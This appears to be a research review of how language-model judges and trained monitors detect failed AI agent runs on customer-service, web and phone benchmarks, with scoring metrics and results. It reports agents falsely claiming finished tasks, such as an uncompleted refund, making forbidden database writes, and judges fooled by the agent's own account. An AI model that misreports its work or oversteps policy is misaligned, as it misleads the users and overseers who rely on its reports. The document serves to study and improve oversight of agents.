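# Zero-shot language-model judges and trained monitors for detecting failed AI agent runs

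## What are zero-shot judges and trained monitors, and how are they scored?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, change a booking, run code or operate a website. Agents often fail. Some failures end in an error or a crash, but many end in a fluent, polite message. A company that runs thousands of agents a day can't have a person read every transcript, so it needs an automatic way to estimate from the record of a run whether the agent failed.

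A zero-shot judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the record of a run and a prompt asking whether the agent did what the user wanted. It has not been trained on runs with known outcomes. A trained monitor is any scorer fitted to past runs, from a simple word counter to a fine-tuned language model. Published results for both range from worse than guessing to nearly perfect. Some of that spread reflects real differences in skill, but much of it arises because studies detect different things, use runs with very different failure rates, and report different measures.

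### One run, from the request to the database

A customer tells an airline's customer-service agent that she is ill and wants to cancel a trip and get her 686 dollars back. The agent calls `get_user_details` and `get_reservation_details`, which return her profile and an economy booking with travel insurance. The airline's policy allows a full refund for health reasons if the customer bought insurance, so she is due the refund. The agent lists what it is about to do, and she says yes. The agent then tells her that it has cancelled the trip and that the money will reach her card in five to seven business days.

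The agent never called `cancel_reservation`, so the booking is still active in the database and no refund is on its way. The refund amount in this example comes from a case in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), where an airline agent reported a 686-dollar refund but the database held no record of it. A failure like this, in which the agent reports that an unfinished task is done, is a false success. If the agent had said that it couldn't cancel the trip and handed the customer to a colleague, the run would be an honest failure.

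The trajectory, also called the run or the transcript, consists of the request, the messages, the tool calls and everything the tools returned. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, writes it as $(g, s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a)$, where $g$ is the goal, each of the $T$ steps $s_i$ holds a thought, a tool call and what the tool returned, and $a$ is the final reply. The trajectory doesn't include the final state of the database, so a judge has to infer it, here from the absence of a single call.

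Neither a confident closing message nor a visible write to the database is enough to tell whether a run succeeded. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't check the policy, so an agent can cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow it to cancel. The closing message is then true, but the run is still a failure. If the customer had no insurance, the correct run would end with the agent refusing and leaving the database unchanged.

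### τ-bench and τ²-bench

The airline's tools and rules come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that supplies much of the evidence on judges and monitors. It simulates customer-service desks for a retailer (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools, and has to find out the rest by asking. Each task is annotated with the database writes that a correct agent would make. Yao and colleagues repeatedly reran the tasks and edited the instructions until, as far as they could tell, each task had only one correct final database.

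The grade is the product of two yes-or-no checks, $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as the string "54.04" for a price. There is no partial credit, so one wrong item number in an otherwise correct exchange gives zero.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps both domains of its predecessor and adds a third, telecom, in which the customer also has tools. There are 30 of them, all acting on a simulated phone. The paper calls this setting dual control, because both the agent and the customer can change the state of the world. For example, the phone might be in airplane mode with a badly seated SIM card, and the agent has to talk the customer through fixing both. A program combines small faults like these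 into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. It scores telecom runs only by checking assertions about the final state, such as that the phone has service.

The share of runs that fail, called the base rate, depends on the agent as much as on the tasks. Advani collected 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight recent model families, and 1,730 (about 18%) failed. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the two original τ-bench desks. Only 64 of its 660 runs succeeded, so about 90% failed. Several of the measures below change with the base rate.

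### Ground truth and its errors

Ground truth is the outcome against which a judge's verdict is scored. On τ-bench it comes from a check of the final state, which is fast and repeatable but not always right. Yao and colleagues read through 40 failed retail runs and traced 4 of them to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, which they then fixed. Simulated customers also deviate from their instructions. Barres and colleagues had people annotate conversations and found customer errors serious enough to make the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. A judge that clears the agent in such a run is arguably right, but its verdict is scored as a miss because the run is labeled a failure.

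Flawed runs marked as successes seem more common than good runs marked as failures. Yao and colleagues warn that a passing grade may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the policy and still passes. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counts as successes. "Success" on these benchmarks therefore means reaching the right end state, even if the agent broke rules along the way, and a strict judge that flags those violations will be marked as raising false alarms.

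Programming tasks are usually scored with hidden tests, which run on the agent's work after it has finished. AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in mail, payment and music apps, similarly tests the state of the apps. Tests can reject a correct solution that their author didn't foresee, or accept a wrong one because they check too little. Mohammadi cites a report of "lucky passes" on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs.

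Expert labels cover questions that no state check can answer, such as whether the agent claimed to have finished. Advani sorted failed runs into false successes and honest failures by searching closing messages for telltale phrases, then had a person label 200 of them independently. The two sets of labels agreed on 91.5%. That is good agreement, but 17 labels were still open to argument on a question that sounds easy. In 11 of those cases, the person found claims mixed with hedges in the message.

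Mohammadi avoids annotation by creating failures artificially. A scripted agent at a simulated support desk completes each case correctly, a program inserts one fault at a known step, and a replay produces what the tools would then have returned. This makes the labels exact but the failures less realistic. The program inserts six types of fault in equal numbers, but when a real model handled 60 cases at the same desk, all 13 failures that the checker could catch were of one type, stopping too early.

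### What goes into a judge and what comes out

Advani's set-up is typical. The judge receives a short description of its role, the full transcript, and the question whether the agent successfully completed the user's task. It returns two fields, a verdict (`completed`, true or false) and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. To compare runs, Advani turns the pair into one failure score:

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - c & \text{if the verdict is "completed"} \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

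A run that the judge labels completed with confidence 0.92 scores 0.08, and a run it labels incomplete with confidence 0.70 scores 0.70. Other studies ask the model for a number from 0 to 100, or use the probability it assigns to the answer "yes".

A zero-shot judge isn't trained on labelled runs, but its prompt can still include help, so its results are hard to interpret without knowing what the prompt contained. Advani also tried adding a checklist of things to verify, and a version with the benchmark's own task specification and list of expected actions, which gave the judge more information than the agent had. Researchers also vary how much of the run the judge sees. One of Advani's versions removes the closing message, and another removes everything the agent wrote, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results. Mohammadi's judge sees the least, only the request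 and the final reply. If an agent refunds the right amount but skips the eligibility check, its reply can be identical to that of a correct run, and this judge can't tell the two apart.

### What goes into a trained monitor

Advani's simplest monitor uses up to 30,000 words and word pairs from a transcript and gives less weight to those that appear in most transcripts (TF-IDF). A logistic regression then fits one weight per term so that the weighted sum separates two groups of past runs, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each new run. A larger model can replace the regression, and Advani also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text model with 184 million parameters.

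These monitors need past runs that are known to have failed, and they learn whatever definition of failure the labels use. Advani's monitor is trained on false successes and true successes, without honest failures, so a high score means that a run resembles a false claim of success, which isn't quite the same as having failed. Such data also usually includes many attempts at the same task by different models. Unless the test tasks are kept separate from the training tasks, a monitor can score well by memorising names and order numbers.

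A company that has just deployed an agent may have no labelled failures at all. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor for that situation, which they fit to successful runs only. Just before each action, the agent's network holds an internal state, a list $h_t$ of $d$ numbers (4,096 of them for Llama-3.1-8B). From a set of trusted successful runs they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number, and then measure how far a new step lies from normal:

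$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

A run's score is its largest $z_t$. The alarm threshold also comes from the trusted runs. Setting it at the 90th percentile of their scores means that about one good run in ten will trigger an alarm.

Naagarajan and Streif call this method label-free. It needs no failure labels, but someone still has to know that the trusted runs succeeded. It also uses how unusual a run is as a proxy for how wrong it is, so an agent that solves a rare request correctly may score high. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the same internal states with both outcomes labelled, and that version does need known failures.

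### Recall, precision and the base rate

Treat failure as the positive class, the thing to detect. Every run then falls into one of four groups: failures that the scorer flags (true positives, TP), failures that it misses (false negatives, FN), successes that it flags (false positives, FP) and successes that it lets pass (true negatives, TN). Three ratios follow:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

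Recall looks only at failures, and the false-alarm rate looks only at successes. Precision mixes the two groups, so it depends on how large each one is. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of failures and flags 10% of successes. Here is what it does to 1,000 runs:

| Share of runs that fail | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 24% |
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 6% |
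| 87% | 522 of 870 | 13 of 130 | 98% |

Nothing about the monitor changes between the rows. For recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The bottom row is close to the results of a real test. One version of Naagarajan and Streif's monitor had a recall of 63% with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Its precision was 0.98 on a pool of runs where 87% had failed, but they calculated that its precision would be 0.25 in a deployment where 5% of runs fail and 0.06 where 1% fail.

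Small test sets make this worse. In Mohammadi's experiment, the best judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, precision would be 0.55 rather than 1 if 5% of runs were faulty.

Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Like precision, F1 depends on the share of runs that are faulty. One of Mohammadi's judges flagged 397 of 400 runs, which makes it useless, but its F1 was still 0.852 because 300 of the runs were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty, flagging every run would have given an F1 just under 0.10.

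### Measures of ranking

Recall and precision require a threshold: above this score, raise a flag. AUROC does without one. Take every possible pair of one failed run and one successful run, and count how often the failed run has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{fail}} > s_{\text{success}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{fail}} = s_{\text{success}})$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the scorer tends to rank successes as more failure-like than failures. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of pairs ranked correctly. Because each pair contains one failure and one success, AUROC doesn't depend on the failure rate, which makes it the fairest single number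 for comparing studies whose failure rates differ. However, it averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones that would flag half of all successful runs.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, puts more weight on the top of the list. Sort the runs from most to least suspicious, go down the list, and at each position $k$ compute the precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ so far:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\, P_k$$

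Ordering runs at random gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate. For detecting failures, that would be about 0.18 on Advani's τ²-bench runs and about 0.90 on Naagarajan and Streif's τ-bench runs. An AUPRC of 0.80 would be excellent on Advani's runs but worse than guessing on Naagarajan and Streif's, so readers can't interpret a paper's AUPRC without the base rate.

### Ranking and calibration

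A judge that outputs 0.7 invites the reading that the run has a 70% chance of having failed. It is calibrated if that reading holds: of all the runs it gives 70%, about 70% fail. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the runs into groups with similar scores, often ten, and in each group $m$ compare the average stated probability $\bar p_m$ with the share $\bar y_m$ that failed. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size $n_m$ out of $N$ runs:

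$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_m - \bar y_m \rvert$$

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, skips the grouping. It is the mean squared distance between each stated probability $p_i$ and what happened, with $y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a success:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

A scorer can be well calibrated without ranking runs well, and vice versa. A scorer that gives every failure 0.99 and every success 0.90 has an AUROC of 1, because it never puts a success above a failure. But it assigns a 90% chance of failure to runs that all succeeded, so if 5% of runs fail, its ECE is about 0.86. A scorer that gives every one of these runs 0.05 has an ECE of 0, because 5% of them do fail, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't pick out runs for review. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, but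 on its own it would still strongly favor the constant scorer, which gets 0.05 while the perfect ranker gets 0.77 (lower is better).

The second scorer's defect is more serious. Anyone with some labelled runs can repair the first scorer by mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0, but the second can't be repaired because its scores contain no information about individual runs. Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on the use. A team that reviews the 50 most suspicious runs each day needs only a good ranking, but a system that releases refunds without review whenever the estimated chance of failure is below 2% needs that estimate to be accurate. Calibration also depends on the share of runs that fail. Mohammadi notes that ECE and the Brier score change with this share, as precision and F1 do, so probabilities that fit a test set where half the runs fail will usually be far too high in a service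 where 5% fail.

### Which class counts as positive

All the formulas above treat failure as the positive class. Some studies treat success as the positive class instead, which changes what precision and recall measure. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 50 failures, the monitor flags 30 failures and 95 successes, and lets through 855 successes and 20 failures. With failure as the positive class, its precision is 24% and its recall is 60%. With success as the positive class, the same verdicts give a precision of 98% (855 out of 875) and a recall of 90% (855 out of 950). AUROC stays the same if the scores are also reversed, but AUPRC changes because random guessing now scores 0.95 instead of 0.05.

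The negative class can also differ between benchmarks. On τ²-bench, Advani's main AUROC measures how well a judge separates false successes from true successes. On AppWorld, the set given to the judges contained no successful runs, so the AUROC measures how well a judge separates false successes from honest failures. Both AUROCs range from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing, but a judge could do well on one and badly on the other.

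## How often do zero-shot judges get the outcome of a run right?

Zero-shot judges agree with human labels on between about 58% and 97% of runs. Differences in model strength explain some of that range, but the share of runs that failed and how much of the outcome is visible in the transcript seem to explain at least as much. Readers can't infer either of these two factors from an accuracy figure alone.

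### Web agents in 2025

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for judges of web agents. It contains 1,302 runs by four models on 351 tasks, ranging from shopping and posting on forums to office work in ServiceNow, a business software platform. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning of every run and recorded whether it had succeeded. On one subset, a second annotator agreed with the first in 89.3% of cases, so even a very good judge would probably disagree with these labels about one time in ten.

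None of the 12 judges received everything the experts saw. Two received the agent's thoughts and actions plus the final screen, either as a screenshot or as a caption written by another model. A third received a model-written summary of how the pages changed from step to step. The other nine used a simpler prompt that showed only the last page, as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and text.

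Precision here is the share of approved runs that had succeeded. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision, 69.8%, and approved 83.1% of the successful runs. The worst judge had a precision of 52.5%. Lù and colleagues concluded that judges were not yet a reliable way to measure what agents can do, since at least three in ten of the runs each judge approved had failed.

That verdict is fair for their runs, but most of those runs were failures, and this lowers precision. Across agents on the three largest benchmarks, the experts' success rates average about 27%. With precision $P$, recall $r$ and a share $\pi$ of successful runs, the share $f$ of failed runs that a judge approves is

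$$f = \frac{r\pi(1-P)}{P(1-\pi)}$$

If 27% of runs in the whole test set succeeded, the GPT-4o judge approved about 13% of failed runs and was right on roughly 86% of all runs. Marking every run as failed would have been right on 73%. On a set where half the runs succeed, the same judge would have a precision of about 86%.

A GPT-4o mini judge that saw the last page as a screenshot had a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 78.3%. Without any view of the page, its precision fell only to 60.7% and its recall to 73.9%. The judge apparently based most of its verdict on the agent's own account of the run. In one case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened one from the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and the judge approved.

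### Programmatic checks make mistakes too

The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any judge's, but they rejected 44% of the runs that experts accepted (a recall of 55.9%). In one WebArena task, for example, the agent has to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check accepts only the park's name, so an agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails.

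The effect on measured success rates is large. These are the figures for WebArena, a set of simulated websites:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimates every agent's success rate, while the rules underestimate it. Both also rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. So when a judge and a programmatic check disagree, either could be wrong, at least where the check compares strings. Checks that inspect the state of an app can be much more accurate. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the built-in checker matched human labels on 94.6% of runs.

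### Phone agents in 2026

That last figure comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, who repeated the exercise for agents that operate Android phones. They collected 931 runs by four agents in 59 apps, and two to four graduate students labelled each run. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels before discussing the rest. The set is nearly balanced, with 52.8% successes. They tested six judging methods on five models each, for a total of 30 judges.

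Their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge was also one of the simplest. It gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run, and had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 96.3%. By the calculation above, the 2025 GPT-4o judge would reach a precision of about 87% on a set with this share of successes. Web pages and phone screens are different tests, but the apparent rise in precision from 70% to 88% may be due more to the higher share of successes than to better judging. That is a less likely explanation for the gain in recall.

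Purpose-built methods were never significantly more accurate than the simple method on the same model, while switching models changed each method's accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Giving the judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, partly because an agent can finish the task and then navigate away from the evidence.

Errors of this size can reorder a leaderboard. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and source benchmark by human labels, then by each judge's verdicts. Some combinations moved by as many as 13 places. The most accurate judge's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, and the lowest correlation for any judge was 0.69.

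A judge's errors distort the ranking of agents less when they fall evenly across the agents. One judge built on Qwen2.5-VL approved 98.2% of the successful runs but so many failed ones that its estimates of success rates were off by 17 points on average. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.92, presumably because it overrated nearly all the agents. The judge with the correlation of 0.69 rejected a third of the successful runs, and its rejections evidently affected some agents more than others. Across the 30 judges, precision had no correlation with how well a judge ranked agents, while F1 had a correlation of 0.90.

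The least accurate judge in the study was a trained one, WebJudge-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on web runs. Its accuracy was 76.3%, a tenth of a point below the worst of the 30 prompted judges. The three-stage procedure it comes from doesn't explain the low score, since the same procedure reached 87.6% with GPT-5-mini. The remaining possible causes are the model's small size, its training on browser pages instead of phone screens, and the original web prompts, which Wang and colleagues reworded for GPT-5-mini but not for WebJudge-7B. They didn't separate these causes or test the same small model without the fine-tuning, so the result can't show whether training on web runs made it less accurate or just didn't help enough.

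### Consistency and correctness

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that a team without labelled runs can be badly misled if it checks a judge by running it twice. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, worked through 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, with 24 runs per task and 2,160 in total. In three quarters of the runs, Im added safeguards that checked each database write before the agent made it, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden writes.

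GPT-4.1-mini then judged every run twice. It received the transcript and the simulated customer's instructions, but not the correct final state or the airline's or shop's policy. The combined verdict was a pass if either verdict was a pass. The two verdicts matched in 98.2% of runs, but the combined verdict matched the benchmark's own check, which Im calls native scoring, in only 56.2%.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
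|---|---|---|
| Native scoring passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Native scoring failed | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed 92.3% of the runs that native scoring marked as failures. A program that passed every run without reading the transcript would have agreed with native scoring 53.4% of the time, less than three percentage points below the judge.

Cohen's kappa expresses this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two raters who hand out passes at the same rates but independently of each other, then

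$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. From the counts above, $p_e$ is 0.531 and kappa is about 0.07. The 98.2% also looks less impressive because a judge that passes about 95% of runs at random would match its own earlier verdict about 90% of the time.

In the phone study, Wang and colleagues applied their simple method three times to 100 runs. The verdict changed on 6 runs with GPT-5-mini and on 4 with Gemini 3 Flash. These judges were slightly less stable than Im's but right far more often. Repetition measures random error, and Im's judge made hardly any. Its errors were systematic, so averaging more verdicts would not have corrected them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tests judges on research and coding tasks, also reports diminishing returns from majority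 voting.

Comparing two different judges is a better test, but it also doesn't show whether their verdicts are correct. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 checklist verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72. The same judge was more lenient in 648 of the 715 disagreements, but the benchmark has no human labels yet for these verdicts, so nobody can say which standard is right. Both judges could also be wrong on many of the items where they agree.

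Raw agreement is a poor guide even when comparing a judge with a program. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a rule-based check with a DeepSeek judge on whether the tool results in a run support the agent's answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because the rule marked only 20.9% of answers as supported and the judge only 6.4%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09.

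### What human labels add to Im's comparison

Native scoring might have been wrong in those 929 runs. To check, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the benchmark's answer. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about whether to change the database. Im weighted the sample to estimate results for all 2,160 runs.

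The benchmark's native scoring agreed with the humans on whether the task was handled correctly in 81.8% of runs. The judge agreed with them in 58.4%, and answering "yes" every time would have matched them in 56.8%. Nearly all the judge's errors were undeserved passes, which made up 39.9% of all runs. Native scoring wrongly failed 11.2% of all runs and wrongly passed 7.0%.

On policy compliance, the two annotators who wrote the reference labels agreed with each other on only 65% of runs at first, and on 74% after they met to narrow the criterion. No automatic evaluator beat a rule that answers "compliant" every time. Because the annotators themselves found it hard to agree, a low score on this question is weaker evidence against the judges than a low score on the other questions.

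The clearest failures were 11 forbidden writes, in which the agent changed the database although the policy required it to refuse. In a typical case, an airline agent cancels a ticket the customer wasn't entitled to cancel. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the judge, marked all 11 runs as successful. Im had shortened long transcripts, but the judge still passed 10 of the 11 when given the full text. It also passed all 11 when the prompt included the policy.

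Im also tried stronger models and a rule that makes no model call. The rule compares two facts, whether the task calls for a database write and whether one happened, and fails the run if they differ. All the judges in this table read full transcripts:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
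| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule's perfect score in the first column follows from how Im defines the 11 runs. A run counts if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the agent made a write that the task didn't call for. The rule checks for exactly that kind of write, so it couldn't have missed any of the 11. The rule also needs someone to specify for each task whether a write should happen, which the judges aren't given.

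The middle column is a fairer test because it covers all 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had wrongly written or wrongly held back. The rule misses more than half of them, mostly runs in which the agent made an expected write but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy catches ten more than the rule, but it also marks 11 fully correct runs as failures, compared with 2 for the rule. Im found no significant difference between the two in overall agreement with the annotators, though the sample is too small to show that they are equal.

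Adding the policy to the prompt did not help the weaker models and made GPT-5.6 Sol nearly useless as a filter. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 51 of the 53 wrong write decisions but marked 73% of the fully correct runs as failures. The same model can err in opposite directions depending on whether its prompt includes the policy, so a team that changes a judge's prompt has to measure its error rates again. All of Im's judges come from one company, and other models may respond differently.

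### Judges that may inspect the environment

The judges discussed so far had to infer the outcome from a record of the run. A judge with tools can look at the database, open the file or search the web before it answers. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps on 155 tasks and 516 runs. The tasks cover web research, file systems and databases, and editing documents in PowerPoint, Word and Excel. For all but the web research tasks, they replayed each agent's actions to rebuild the final state and then let the judge explore it.

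The reported F1 scores treat success as the positive class. Access to the environment raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that always answers "success" has an F1 of about 67 on an evenly split set, so without that access both models had a lower F1 than a judge that reads nothing. F1 penalizes strict judges in particular, and a score below 67 doesn't mean that the verdicts carried no information.

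The gains varied widely by task. For GPT-5-mini, tools added 31 points on PowerPoint and 24 on Word, but 7 on file systems and 2 on databases. One likely reason is that a log of database commands shows most of what happened to the data, while a log of clicks and keystrokes shows little of how the slide ended up. The office samples are small, with only 24 runs for Word, so the exact gains there are uncertain.

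Shi and colleagues' claim that their judges with tools beat the best models without them holds for DeepSeek-V3.2 but not for GPT-5-mini, which scored 72.4 with tools while Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any. A stronger model can therefore partly make up for the lack of tools. More rounds of inspection helped, with most of the gain in the first few. More reasoning before the verdict didn't reliably help. For example, GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high.

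Inspection requires somebody to preserve or rebuild the final state. In a live service, the judge would also need access to customer data before the next transaction changes it.

### Testing a 95% accuracy figure

Some studies report much higher accuracy. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that designs teams of agents automatically and uses a prompted monitor to diagnose failures in each run. The monitor reads the log and marks nine types of failure as present or absent, including needless repetition, lost context and drifting off the task. The researchers annotated 100 runs on exam questions and mathematics problems for all nine types, producing 900 yes-or-no labels. GPT-4o-mini matched 94.9% of them, and the best of three other models matched 96.6%.

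Whether that is good depends on how often the failures occur, which Yue and colleagues don't report. One clue is that, for a separate experiment, they built a random monitor that marks each type as present 11% of the time. If 11% is also the true rate, 99 of the 900 labels are "present", and a monitor that always answers "absent" makes 99 errors and scores 89%. GPT-4o-mini made 46 errors, which is a real improvement, but it might still have missed up to 46 of the 99 failures. If the true rate is 5%, always answering "absent" scores 95%, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini did.

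The 94.9% figure also measures accuracy on individual labels, not whole runs. If errors were independent, a monitor with that accuracy would get all nine labels right in only about 62% of runs. None of the nine labels records whether the final answer was correct. Several describe things a reader can find directly in the log, such as the same answer appearing more than three times in a row.

Agreement can still be high after correcting for chance. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compares a judge with human verdicts on 941 separate criteria for runs by Claude Opus 4.8. They agreed on about 96%, with a kappa of 0.90. When the judge was run twice, its two sets of verdicts differed from each other about as often as each differed from the human verdicts. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents that adapt to a user's preferences, reports 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89 on single criteria across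 100 runs. In both benchmarks the judge checked a list of specific requirements one at a time, which is a much narrower job than deciding whether a whole run succeeded.

### Easy and hard settings

Judges do best when they can see the answer in one place. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests this on coding agents, with three annotators for each of 200 cases. Judges agreed strongly with the annotators on whether an agent had read certain files or damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking its actions through a long log and working out their combined effect.

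When the transcript doesn't show the outcome, judges err in both directions. A phone agent in Wang and colleagues' study added songs to a playlist queue through a pop-up menu but never opened the queue, and the judges marked the run as failed although the songs were in the queue. Another agent typed the right text under the right filename in a note-taking app but never saved it, and the judges passed that run because the screen looked as it should. More screenshots wouldn't help in either case, but checking the app's data would show the outcome.

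The forbidden airline cancellation is hard to judge for another reason. The transcript shows the call to `cancel_reservation` and its result, but the judge has to work out from the fare class, the insurance and several pages of policy whether the cancellation was allowed. Judges can do this poorly even when people find the question easy. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge of policy compliance was tested on 207 cases in which human annotators agreed almost perfectly. It found 90% of the violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Flagging every case would have been nearly as precise, since 20% of them were violations.

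The comparison is much simpler when the standard is written down in advance. Im's write rule needs one fact per task, and the judges with a kappa near 0.9 had a list of requirements. For a customer-service agent, this suggests recording every database write and specifying when each type of request allows one. That would catch an agent that cancels a ticket when no cancellation is allowed, but not one that cancels the wrong passenger's ticket.

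## Can judges detect an agent that wrongly reports success?

A company most needs a monitor for failures that the agent reports as successes. If an agent admits that it couldn't cancel a booking, the customer can phone someone, but if it wrongly reports success, the booking stays active and nobody notices until the refund fails to arrive. These failures look hard for a judge to detect because it reads the same reassuring message as the customer.

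Advani tested five judges on runs where the agent wrongly reported success and concluded that the judges fail systematically, while text classifiers that take about a millisecond per run do far better. The finding about the judges mostly holds up. The classifiers' advantage also looks real, but it is smaller than in the paper's headline figures, and it nearly disappears when the classifier has seen no labelled runs from the service it monitors.

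### Sorting the failures

Advani took the τ²-bench runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They cover eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani sorted the failed runs by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of text patterns. The first list matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The second matches admissions such as "I cannot" and transfers to a human agent. It also matches questions like "shall I proceed", which mean the run stopped before the agent had acted.

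A failure that matches only the first list counts as a false success, and one that matches only the second counts as an honest failure. Failures that match both lists or neither are ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
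| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 runs | 753 runs | 361 runs |

Agents wrongly report success in a smaller share of their failures in telecom, where the customer also has tools and can see whether the phone works. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but that remains a guess because telecom is the only such domain and had just 15 false successes. The share also varies by model, from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model reasons at length before it replies, but it tended to use that reasoning to justify why the action should have worked, without checking that it had.

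The patterns, which are two lists of phrases, agreed with the human labeller on 91.5% of the validation sample. GPT-5, working from the same definitions, agreed on 83.5%.

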